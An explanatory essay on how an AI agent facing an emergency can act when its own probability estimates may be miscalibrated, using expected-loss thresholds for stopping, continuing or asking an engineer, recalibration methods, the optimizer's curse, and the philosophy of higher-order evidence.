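# Acting in emergencies when an AI's own probability estimates may be wrong

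## The choice an agent faces in an emergency

An emergency is a situation where serious harm is possible, some of it irreversible, and whoever must respond has little time to find out what is happening. In some settings, the responder is now an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out actions itself instead of only giving advice. The agent uses the signals it receives to estimate how likely the danger is, and this estimate may be wrong. The problem is what the agent should do when it has reason to doubt its estimate and no time to resolve the doubt.

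*Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Sweden trained to defend an industrial network. At each interval, the agent uses six counts of network traffic to infer how far an intruder may have got. It can then do nothing, reset one of three supervisory computers, reset one of two water-tank processes, or reset every machine in two parts of the network at once. It has no option to ask an operator. A reset renews the machine's credentials and changes its network address, but it can also interrupt production. The agent therefore has to decide, from noisy evidence, whether a suspected attack justifies the risk of an outage.

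This kind of choice is hard because it combines high stakes with irreversible harm and little time for review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI models to build, defend and test software, grades actions by several properties before allowing a machine to take them. It puts reversibility first because it "converts an error into a cost". Operators can restart a reactor after an unnecessary shutdown, but they cannot undo a meltdown. The paper measures time pressure as the time available for a decision divided by the time a competent person needs to review it. When this ratio falls below one, nobody can review and approve the action in time.

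Economists have long advised caution before irreversible steps. *Metis AI* (2026) summarises two classic arguments. Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that the ability to choose differently later is itself valuable when new information may still arrive, and Dixit and Pindyck concluded in 1994 that an irreversible commitment needs stronger justification than an ordinary one. Dixit and Pindyck were considering commitments whose timing is flexible. An emergency removes that flexibility, and waiting may itself be irreversible because the damage can happen while the agent gathers evidence. The advice to keep one's options open then doesn't settle whether to act or wait.

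Emergencies also tend to look unlike the past, as the operators of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania found on 28 March 1979. The *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes how a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it as steam, while the instruments showed the valve as closed. No gauge measured the water over the core, because the vessel was always full in normal operation. The staff instead relied on the water level in the pressurizer, another part of the cooling system, and assumed that a high level there meant the core was covered. With the valve open, that assumption was wrong. The staff took the danger seriously but misjudged what it was. They saw that the pressurizer might fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated and partially melted.

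### When a stated probability deserves trust

A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, when a calibrated system gives a failure a probability of 30%, a failure occurs in about 30 of every 100 such cases. In symbols, P(failure | p̂) = p̂ for every stated probability p̂ that the system uses. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, explains that if the stated probabilities are calibrated, treating them as true and choosing accordingly is the best policy among those that use only those probabilities. This is guaranteed on average over many cases, but not in any single case.

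A calibrated system can be nearly useless. Suppose that 2 of every 100 warnings at a plant are real. A program that assigns every warning a 2% probability of being real is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell real warnings from false ones. Simeone uses the same example to distinguish calibration from accuracy.

Checking calibration takes many cases, and emergencies are rare. Suppose a system has estimated a 30% chance of failure ten times, and failure occurred in three of those cases. That record matches the estimate exactly, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the true frequency runs from about 7% to 65%. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, add that full calibration is very hard to achieve when there are many possible outcomes, and that weaker guarantees are consistent with a range of true probabilities.

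Overconfidence means stating probabilities that are more extreme, or more favourable, than the outcomes justify. An agent can be overconfident about its own accuracy, as when it claims to be 95% sure of its diagnoses but gets 80 in 100 right. It can also be overconfident about the safety of the plant, as when it puts the chance of a failure at 1% in situations where 5 in 100 become failures. An agent can have the first kind without the second. For example, if it is far too sure of a diagnosis that the cooling has failed, it overestimates the danger. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) reports that eight language models were overconfident about their own accuracy in about two thirds of test conditions, on tasks such as predicting loan approvals.

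A situation is out of distribution when it is unlike the data used to train a system, or unlike the data its developers used to check its calibration. Suppose the developers of a cooling monitor checked it on 10,000 readings, all from days between 0 and 30 degrees, and found that events it rated 30% likely happened 30% of the time. On a 42-degree day the monitor may still give an estimate of 30%, but there is no record of how accurate its estimates are at that temperature. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with their pressurizer gauge.

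With today's large models, it is harder to tell which inputs are unfamiliar. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, point out that these models are trained in several stages on different data, some of it undisclosed. An input can be familiar from one stage but not another, such as a coding request in a format that the later training on instructions never covered. The models also often fail silently, giving a fluent wrong answer when they should have abstained.

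Data can be scarce even in a simulated plant. The KTH researchers recorded 40,000 half-minute periods of traffic, but a full model of their small network would have needed roughly 100 million measurements. They did not study other network layouts or kinds of attack. According to Pogorelec, their best agent updates its probability estimates using a built-in description of how the attacker behaves. If an attacker behaved differently, the agent would still calculate probabilities from that incorrect description.

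### The cooling example

Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. For example, an option with a 10% chance of losing 50 and a 90% chance of losing nothing has an expected loss of 5. An agent that minimises expected loss chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, so its choice depends on its probability estimates.

An AI agent controls a plant. Its sensors show signs of a cooling failure, which may be real or may come from a faulty sensor. The agent can stop the plant, continue, or ask the engineer on duty and keep running until the answer comes. Stopping costs 1, which fixes the unit. A real failure costs 20 if nobody stops the plant in time. Asking costs 0.1, for the engineer's time. Let p be the probability that the failure is real, and d the chance that a real failure does its damage before the engineer answers. The engineer, by assumption,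 is always right. The expected losses are:

- stop: 1
- continue: 20p
- ask: p(20d + 1 − d) + 0.1

The expression for asking accounts for what can happen after the question. Asking always adds a loss of 0.1. If the failure is real, there is a probability d that the damage happens before the engineer answers, for a loss of 20, and a probability 1 − d that the engineer answers in time and orders a stop, for a loss of 1. If there is no failure, the engineer tells the agent to carry on and the plant loses nothing more.

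If we set the engineer aside for now, stopping and continuing have the same expected loss when 20p = 1, that is, at a probability of 5%. This probability is a threshold, above which stopping has the lower expected loss. Medicine has used such thresholds for decades. *The threshold model revisited* explains that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds the point at which treating and not treating have equal expected utility. That point is 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who is ill and H is the harm of treating someone who is not. In the plant, stopping saves 20 − 1 = 19 when the failure is real and loses 1 when it is not, so the threshold is 1/(1 + 19) = 1/20. An agent that puts the probability of failure at 6% should therefore stop, even though it thinks a failure is quite unlikely.

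The probability needed to justify acting depends on the stakes. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two contrasting examples. Doctors may treat malaria on a modest probability because it kills quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

If the agent can also ask the engineer, and d = 0.1, the expected loss from asking is 2.9p + 0.1. Continuing beats asking when 20p is less than 2.9p + 0.1, which holds for p below 0.1/17.1, or about 0.6%. Asking beats stopping when 2.9p + 0.1 is less than 1, which holds for p below 0.9/2.9, or about 31%. The agent should therefore continue when p is below 0.6%, ask when it is between 0.6% and 31%, and stop when it is higher. For any d, the lower threshold is 0.1/(19(1 − d)) and the upper one is 0.9/(1 + 19d).

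| Chance d that the damage comes before the answer | Continue below | Ask between | Stop above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% and 90% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 0.6% and 31% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1.1% | 1.1% and 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 0.8 | 2.6% | 2.6% and 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 5% | never | 5% |

Delay narrows the middle zone from both ends, but it lowers the upper end far more than it raises the lower one. The zone closes at d = 17/19, about 0.89, where all three options are equally good at p = 5%. Above that value of d, asking is never best, and the agent must choose between stopping and continuing. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived the original, medical version of these zones in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, with a "testing" threshold below which the doctor withholds treatment and a "test-treatment" threshold above which the doctor treats without testing. Here, asking the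 engineer corresponds to the diagnostic test, and the delay corresponds to the test's risks.

The two thresholds in the first row, where d = 0, match a simpler rule. In the model of DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, the human's answer always comes in time, and an agent should act alone only if its probability of being right is at least 1 minus the loss from asking divided by the loss from an error. Asking loses 0.1 and a needless stop loses 1, so the agent needs to be 1 − 0.1/1 = 90% sure of a failure before it stops without asking. Letting a real failure run loses 19 more than stopping, so the agent needs to be 1 − 0.1/19, or about 99.5%, sure of safety before it continues without asking. Even a small delay greatly lowers the threshold for stopping. At d = 0.1, the agent should stop without asking when it is only 31% sure of a failure, although it still thinks a false signal is more likely.

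### What a wrong estimate costs

Suppose the true probability is 20%, meaning that 20 of every 100 situations with these signs are real failures, and d is still 0.1. The expected loss is 1 for stopping, 4 for continuing and 0.68 for asking, so the agent should ask. If it wrongly reports 60%, it stops, which adds 0.32 to the expected loss. If it wrongly reports 0.5%, it continues, which adds 3.32, about ten times as much.

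An agent that mistakenly reports 10% or 30% does no harm by its error, because it asks at either figure. In a single case, an error matters only if it moves the estimate across a threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected cost rises with the size of a systematic bias in either direction. This is consistent with the single-case point because their result averages over many decisions with different true probabilities, and a larger bias puts more of those decisions on the wrong side of the threshold.

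A false alarm is a response to a danger that is not there, and a missed danger is a real one that gets no response in time. Omnilert's AI gun detector has been involved in both. BBC News' *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun* (2025) reports that a 16-year-old pupil's packet of crisps set off an alert in Baltimore. The school's safety team reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal missed the cancellation and contacted the school's police officer, and armed police handcuffed the boy. In the cooling example, a correct answer from the engineer ends the matter, but in Baltimore the correct answer did not reach the person who acted.

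The missed danger came in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, where a 17-year-old shot and killed one classmate and wounded another. The school district and the company said the cameras never had a usable view of the gun, according to Musa's CNN report, *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*. If so, a lower threshold would not have helped, because a threshold only determines how an agent acts on the evidence it has, and the detector had no sign of danger.

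In the plant, a needless stop loses at most 1, while continuing through a certain failure loses 19 more than stopping would have. But the frequency of each error matters as well as its size, so an agent should not always lean towards alarm. If the plant has 1,000 warnings in a year, each with a true failure probability of 0.2%, continuing through all of them has an expected loss of 40. An agent that overrates the danger and stops every time loses 1,000. Which error is worse over a year depends on how often real failures occur among the warnings, which an agent with a doubtful estimate may not know.

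### The main answers

An agent can act on its estimate as it stands and take the option with the smallest expected loss. It can use what it knows about its own errors to correct the estimate before acting on it. It can choose an action that does tolerably well across a range of probabilities. It can defer, handing the decision to an overseer (a human or team with the authority to decide) and waiting for the answer. Or it can switch to a fallback, an action or controller that its designers fixed beforehand for occasions when the agent does not trust its own choice.

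## Correcting the estimate and then acting on it

In the Bayesian view, an agent that doubts its estimate can treat the doubt as one more source of uncertainty about the danger. Bayesians use probabilities to express degrees of belief, whatever the uncertainty is about. In the cooling example, the sensor may be faulty, and so may the reasoning that turns its signal into an estimate. Both possibilities affect how likely a failure is, so the agent should work out a single probability that allows for both and then choose the option with the smallest expected loss.

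The main argument for this position is that the agent's choice implies some probability whether or not the agent calculates one. When d = 0.1, asking the engineer has the smallest expected loss only if the probability of failure is between about 0.6% and 31%. An agent that asks just to be safe is therefore acting as if the probability were in that range, while one that ignores its doubt is acting as if its reasoning could not be wrong. Bayesians prefer to state the doubt as a number, which others can check and improve, although supporters of rules for whole ranges of probabilities deny that one number is enough.

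### Why only the average matters in a single choice

Suppose the agent doesn't know whether 2% or 38% of warnings like this one are real, and finds the two figures equally plausible. Their average is 20%. Continuing has an expected loss of 0.4 if the true figure is 2% and 7.6 if it is 38%, which averages to 4. Asking has expected losses of 0.158 and 1.202 respectively, which average to 0.68. An agent that knows the figure is exactly 20% has the same expected losses, so both agents should ask.

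The averages match because each expected loss is a straight-line function of p. If E[p] is the average of the possible probabilities, weighted by how plausible each one is, then E[20p] = 20E[p] and E[2.9p + 0.1] = 2.9E[p] + 0.1. The spread of the possible probabilities has no effect. An agent that has to choose once, and cannot learn more about p first, can therefore use E[p] in place of the full range of possible probabilities.

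The spread matters if the agent can learn more about p before choosing. Suppose the sensor's maintenance record would show whether the true figure is 2% or 38%. At 2% the agent would ask, with an expected loss of 0.158, and at 38% it would stop, with a loss of 1. The average expected loss is 0.579 instead of 0.68, so reading the record reduces it by 0.101 if reading takes no time. If the two possible figures were 18% and 22%, the average probability would still be 20%, but the agent would ask in either case, so reading the record would not reduce the expected loss. In an emergency there may be no time to read the record, and then only the average probability matters.

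### The chance that the reasoning is flawed

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including doubt about one's own reasoning. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

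Ord and colleagues argue that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. To estimate P(A), they suggest looking separately at the theory, the model built from it and the calculations, since an argument can fail at any of the three. In the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, for example, the designers understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

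The paper's main example is the risk that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. For an earlier collider, the RHIC in the United States, physicists had put the risk from one hypothetical process below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk estimate. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the safety case. The case relied partly on the Earth's survival so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw did not mean that the danger was greater.

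Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN in Geneva might create a black hole. Giddings and Mangano answered with three arguments, the second and third meant to hold if the earlier ones failed. Such black holes should quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make them easier to stop. And if they were both stable and neutral, the long lives of dense stars show that the black holes would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke elsewhere of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a small figure is almost useless as an estimate of the total risk, because the chance of a mistake in the argument is so much larger.

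Ord and colleagues calculated how small the risk from the collider would have to be to be acceptable. The loss of the Earth would mean at least 6.5 billion deaths. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the collider, the probability that the safety argument is flawed and disaster occurs, P(X|not A)P(not A), must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a serious flaw were only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They chose these figures as illustrations and accepted that nobody had much idea of the actual chance of disaster given a flaw. They concluded that the safety report should not be the final word, but they didn't claim that the collider was dangerous.

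Doubt can raise an estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged. The correction raises a tiny estimate, because almost any value of P(X|not A) is higher, and lowers a very high one. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives an example in which the estimate doesn't change. A lottery might be rigged, but there is no more reason to think that someone rigged it for Bob than for anyone else, so Bob's chance of winning stays the same.

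In the cooling example, suppose the agent estimates a 0.5% chance of failure. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that its reasoning is flawed, and that the risk of failure is 20% if so. The corrected probability is:

0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.475%, or about 1.5%

With d = 0.1, the threshold between continuing and asking is about 0.6%, so the correction moves the agent from continuing to asking. At the corrected probability, continuing has an expected loss of 0.295 and asking has an expected loss of 0.143. The correction can also make an agent less cautious. If it estimates a 35% risk of failure, with a 20% chance of a flaw and a 5% risk of failure given a flaw, the corrected risk is 29%, so it should ask the engineer instead of stopping the plant.

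### Learning the correction from past outcomes

If the agent has a record of past estimates and what followed, it can use the record to correct new ones. This is recalibration. Platt (1999) devised the best-known method for a type of classifier whose outputs were scores instead of probabilities. Researchers now use Platt scaling on the probabilities that AI systems state, in the form that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes. For the plant, it would work like this:

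1. Collect past estimates and note whether each failure was real.
2. Convert each estimate p into log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)). An estimate of 50% becomes 0, lower estimates become negative and higher ones positive.
3. Define the corrected probability as q = 1/(1 + e^−(a·logit(p) + b)), and find the values of a and b that make the recorded outcomes most likely. This means minimising −Σ[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)], where y is 1 for a real failure and 0 for a false signal.
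4. Use the same a and b to correct each new estimate.

The number b shifts all the estimates up or down. If b is 0, a value of a below 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, which corrects for estimates that were too extreme, and a value above 1 pushes them away from it. For example, with a = 0.8 and b = 0, an estimate of 60% becomes 58%, while 0.5% becomes 1.4%. In the cooling example, the first change doesn't affect what the agent does, because it stops the plant at either estimate. The second change makes the agent ask instead of continuing.

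Platt also adjusted for having few past cases. As Lin, Lin and Weng explain in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, he replaced the outcomes 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) and 1/(N₋ + 2), where N₊ and N₋ count the cases with each outcome. With 3 real failures and 97 false signals, the targets are 0.8 and about 0.01, so the estimated probability of a real failure can't get close to 1 on the basis of only three failures.

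Recalibration corrects the size of probabilities but adds no evidence about any particular case. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that Platt scaling greatly reduced calibration error but barely changed how well models ranked more likely cases above less likely ones.

A correction can also do harm if it was fitted to the wrong record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that Platt scaling helped its system more when the researchers fitted it to the same kind of questions than when they fitted it to a different set. The system's final version fixed a at √3, which pushes forecasts away from 50% and made them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the same correction to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and the forecaster's accuracy score became 1.7% worse. In the plant, that correction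 would turn an estimate of 0.5% into about 0.01%, and an agent that should have asked the engineer might continue with great confidence.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even if every estimate is right on average, an agent that always chooses the option with the best estimate will tend to overrate its choice. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. An option can look best because it is good or because the error in its estimate is favourable, so choosing the best-looking option also selects for favourable errors. If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the best-looking one is overrated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the error. With ten options, the average rises to 1.54.

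Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the estimate for the option that looks best is, on average, too high or at best exactly right. That option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher, so it is overestimated by at least as much. The truly best option's estimate is right on average, so the best-looking option's estimate can't be too low on average.

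The effect is weaker when the options clearly differ, because errors are then less likely to change which one looks best. But when three options are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is still 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. Their original paper put it at 0.22.

The plant example shows how this can happen with only two options, stopping and continuing, if we leave out the engineer. Suppose 6% of a certain kind of warning are real. The agent's estimates are right on average, but half are 2% and half are 10%. At 10% it stops, with a loss of 1. At 2% it continues and expects to lose 0.4, when the true expected loss is 1.2. Because the agent continues only when its estimate is too low, it expects to lose 0.7 on average but actually loses 1.1.

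Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards a prior, which is what the agent would have believed before making the estimate. When the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the corrected estimate is α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior, where α = 1/(1 + (spread of errors/spread of true values)²). In the plant, all warnings of this kind have the same true probability of 6%, so the spread of true values is zero and α is also zero. The agent should therefore ignore its varying estimates and stop every time, which reduces its loss from 1.1 to 1.

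Shrinking matters most when some estimates are more reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charitable projects, half of them with estimates four times as noisy as the others. True values had the same spread in both groups. Choosing the highest raw estimate meant choosing a noisy project 93% of the time, and that choice was usually wrong. After the formula gave the reliable estimates a weight of 0.8 and the noisy ones 0.2, the choice between the top projects of the two groups was right about 75% of the time. If all the estimates had been equally noisy, with the same prior, shrinking would not have changed their order. An agent in an emergency often has to compare estimates of unequal reliability, because it may know the losses from a shutdown far better than the chance of a failure.

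These corrections can overlap. If the agent's record already includes cases where its reasoning was flawed, recalibration allows for some of that risk, and adding the full P(X|not A)P(not A) term would count that part twice. An agent should apply each correction only to errors that the others have not covered.

### When there is no record of similar cases

Recalibration needs past cases, and a new kind of emergency has none. *Are Calibrated Decision Models Calibrated on Markets?* (2026), a study of stock market forecasts, recalibrated one model only after 104 outcomes were known and another after 26. If 2% of a plant's warnings correspond to real failures, 104 warnings would include about two. The study also tried a simpler correction, which shifts a model's forecasts so that their average matches the long-run frequency of the event. This needed only four forecasts from the model, but that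 frequency came mostly from 35 years of market history.

An agent may also have plenty of past cases that are unlike the current one. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) points out that ordinary Platt scaling assumes errors are uniform across a task. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* was overconfident on questions from one source and underconfident on questions from another. An agent could similarly overrate the danger in routine warnings and underrate it in unusual ones. A correction learned from the routine warnings would then lower its estimate for an unusual warning when it should raise it.

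A Bayesian would use related cases to correct the estimate, and give cases of the new kind more weight as they accumulate. For forecasts, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) fits one correction to all past cases and another to the n cases of the relevant type, then gives the second a weight of n/(n + 50). With 10 cases of that type the weight is one sixth, and with 50 it is one half. With none, the agent relies entirely on the general correction. This is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that the agent's errors in the new emergency resemble its errors elsewhere.

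Shrinkage has the same weakness. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions are supposed to come from. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, warn that Bayesian corrections are sensitive to the choice of prior. In simulations for the paper's 2026 version, a standard shrinkage method did best when the prior was right, but got worse the further the true effects were from what the prior assumed. This is a serious problem in an emergency because shrinking towards a prior from ordinary days, when failures are rare, will lower the estimate when the danger is unusually high.

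### How much the guesses matter

P(not A), the chance that the reasoning is flawed, is usually a guess, and so is P(X|not A), the risk of failure if it is. Bayesians can reply that leaving them out also means guessing, because it assumes the chance of a flaw is zero. They can also check whether the choice depends on the exact values. In the cooling example, if P(X|not A) is 20%, asking is the best option for any P(not A) above about 0.4%, so the agent should ask whether the chance of a flaw is 2% or 30%. If P(not A) is fixed at 5%, asking is the best option for any P(X|not A) above about 2.2%.

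This reply works because asking has little downside and the engineer usually answers in time. If the agent can only stop or continue, the threshold is 5%. With a 20% risk given a flaw, the agent should continue if the probability of a flaw, P(not A), is below about 23% and stop if it is above. If the agent can't tell whether that probability is 15% or 30%, it can still average the two, but its choice then depends on how it weights the two guesses.

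Enormous losses make the problem worse. Suppose a failure would mean a loss of 20 million instead of 20, and the agent estimates its probability at one in a billion. If that estimate is right, continuing has an expected loss of only 0.02. Now add a one in a thousand chance that the agent's reasoning is flawed, and a one in a thousand risk of failure if it is. The expected loss from continuing rises to about 20, almost all of it from these two guessed probabilities. Asking has an expected loss of about 2.1 because of the delay, and stopping still has a loss of 1, so the agent stops the plant at every such warning.

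Ord and colleagues considered the objection that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They replied that nobody knows of a way in which dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to lead to disaster, and the two risks cancel. That reply is weaker for a plant, because continuing could cause harm in an obvious way. But stopping can cause harm too, for instance if a hospital depends on the plant for power. If stopping also carried a one in a million chance of a loss of 20 million, its expected loss would be 21, and continuing would be slightly better. An agent that applies the correction to only one of its options will be biased against that option. Applying it to both removes the bias, but the choice may then depend on which of two tiny, guessed probabilities is larger.

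A second, independent line of reasoning is more useful. If two arguments for safety each have an independent one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. In the example with the loss of 20 million, this lowers the expected loss from continuing to about 0.04, which makes continuing the best option again. The benefit depends on the flaws being independent, and two sensors from the same faulty batch or two copies of the same AI model could easily share a flaw.

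A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objects that a corrected estimate is just another estimate, with the same problem as the first. Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might be wrong, but calculate that this changes little. Even with a 90% chance that reports' figures should be taken at face value, the probability in their example would still be about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original figure. This reply works if the agent can judge reasonably well how likely the correction itself is to be wrong. An agent whose reasoning is impaired, like a pilot short of oxygen, may use the same impaired reasoning to estimate the chance of a flaw and conclude that it is very low.

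## Evidence that one's own reasoning is impaired

Philosophers have studied this kind of self-doubt through the case of a pilot flying alone towards a wilderness airstrip. She wonders whether she could reach another one 50 miles farther away, works out her fuel, becomes extremely confident that she has enough, and begins to turn. Then she notices that her altimeter reads 10,825 feet. At about 10,000 feet, pilots start to worry about hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs judgement while the victim feels normal or even more confident than usual. She feels clear-headed, but she might feel the same if her calculation were badly wrong. *Rational Reflection* (Christensen, 2010) adapted the case from *Lucky to be rational* (Elga, 2008), where the pilot is trying to reach Hawaii.

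The altimeter reading is evidence about whether the pilot's calculation is reliable, not about how much fuel is in the tank. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. The fuel gauge and the map are first-order evidence, because they bear directly on whether she has enough fuel. Philosophers disagree about whether the altimeter reading should make her less confident in her conclusion about the fuel.

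Higher-order evidence can give one person reason to doubt a conclusion that another can still trust. Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, imagines solving a logic puzzle and then learning that his coffee contained a drug that impairs most people's logical reasoning without their noticing. He should doubt his answer. A friend who knows about the drug but hasn't taken it can stay as confident in the answer as before, although she has the same information about the puzzle.

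### The argument for lowering confidence

The argument has four steps:

1. The pilot's confidence that she has enough fuel depends on her calculation.
2. The altimeter gives her good reason to think the calculation may be wrong, and she can't rule this out by how clear-headed she feels.
3. She can't use the calculation itself to dismiss the doubt.
4. Her confidence should therefore match how often someone in her situation gets the right answer.

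Critics mostly attack the third step, which requires the pilot to set the doubtful reasoning aside. Philosophers call this requirement Independence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Higher-Order Evidence*). Without it, she could reason that she has enough fuel, that this is what she concluded, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. The requirement applies even if she is well. Elga argues that she should lose confidence even if she did the sum flawlessly, and Christensen adds that she should do so even if the altimeter is broken, as long as she has no reason to suspect that it is.

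The view in the fourth step is calibrationism. Roger White discussed a simple version in 2009 without defending it. Sliwa and Horowitz, in *Respecting All The Evidence*, explain that under White's rule, people's confidence in a conclusion should equal their expected reliability. This is the average of the reliabilities they might have, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the pilot's fuel calculations are right 99% of the time when she is well and 60% of the time when she is short of oxygen, and there is a 50% chance that she is short of oxygen now. Her confidence should be:

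0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 60% = 79.5%, or about 80%

Ord and colleagues used the same kind of averaging for arguments that might be flawed. The difference in confidence can easily change what she should do. Suppose giving up the farther airstrip is a loss of 1 and running out of fuel is a loss of 50. At 99% confidence, flying on has an expected loss of 0.5, so she should fly on. At 79.5%, the expected loss is 10.25, so she should land at the nearer airstrip.

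The simple rule leaves out how likely the conclusion was to begin with. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* examines what happens if people treat their own reasoning like an instrument, whose reading they combine with what they already believed. Let π be the probability of enough fuel before the calculation, and let r be the chance that the calculation gives the right answer, whichever answer that is. If the result is "enough fuel", the new probability is:

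πr / (πr + (1 − π)(1 − r))

With r = 79.5%, this equals 79.5% only if π is 50%. If the pilot usually has plenty of fuel and π is 90%, the answer is about 97%. If π is 20%, it is about 49%. If her reasoning is no better than a coin toss, she should return to her earlier estimate. White's rule therefore gives the right figure only if the estimate of reliability already accounts for how common each answer is.

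As with the lottery that might be rigged, doubt about an estimate can leave it unchanged if there is no reason to think it is too high rather than too low. Christensen gives an example where there is such a reason. Brayden, a Republican, is 70% confident that the next US president will be a Democrat, then learns that he nearly always overestimates the probability of unpleasant outcomes, so he should lower his estimate. Hypoxia isn't known to bias estimates in a particular direction. But the pilot is already almost certain, so her confidence can't be much too low, and it may be far too high.

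### Following a plan and making one

In *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018), Schoenfield defends calibrationism by asking which policy would make the pilot's beliefs more accurate. The answer depends on whether the pilot can be sure of following the policy correctly.

One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the pilot's evidence always favours one answer with 99% probability, and she reads it correctly when she is well. If she could always be 99% confident in the answer the evidence favours, even when short of oxygen, her average inaccuracy would be about 0.01. No calibrationist policy does as well. But a pilot who merely plans to do this will be 99% confident in whatever answer she calculates, which is right only 79.5% of the time, so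 her average inaccuracy will be 0.201. If she plans to be 79.5% confident in that answer instead, it will be 0.163.

Schoenfield proves that planning to match one's reliability does best on every "strictly proper" measure of accuracy, meaning one on which anyone with a given set of probabilities expects that set to score better than any other. She compares the rival plan to planning a holiday on the moon. That holiday would be more exciting than camping, but anyone who plans it will probably end up moping at home.

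According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Horowitz has raised two objections. First, if good results are enough to justify a plan, then "have a sandwich before reasoning" might count as a rule of rational belief. Second, the best plan may differ from person to person, so there may be no general case for lowering confidence. These problems for a theory of rationality matter less to someone writing procedures for pilots, who could include eating beforehand if it made pilots more accurate and could write different procedures for different pilots.

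### The argument for keeping the conclusion

Suppose the tank holds 40 gallons and the longer flight needs 32. The pilot then has enough fuel, whether or not she is hypoxic. Smithies makes the general point in *The Epistemic Function of Higher-Order Evidence* that a conclusion that follows logically from its premises still follows when another premise is added, even "I botched the calculation because of hypoxia". Hypoxia doesn't make the pilot misread the gauges either, so the premises are as likely as before. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion just as strongly after she looks at the altimeter, and setting it aside would mean ignoring good evidence.

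Standard Bayesian updating seems to give the same result. Before take-off, the pilot could have asked how likely she would be to have enough fuel if the gauges later showed certain readings. Her oxygen level during the flight would not have affected the answer, so if she adopts that probability when she sees those readings, she will ignore the altimeter. She could instead have asked how likely she would be to have enough fuel if her calculation came out a certain way at 10,825 feet, and the answer to that does depend on her oxygen. But *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that this approach can't be combined with real uncertainty about what it is rational to believe, which most calibrationists think the pilot has. It suggests that they drop the claim that she has this uncertainty.

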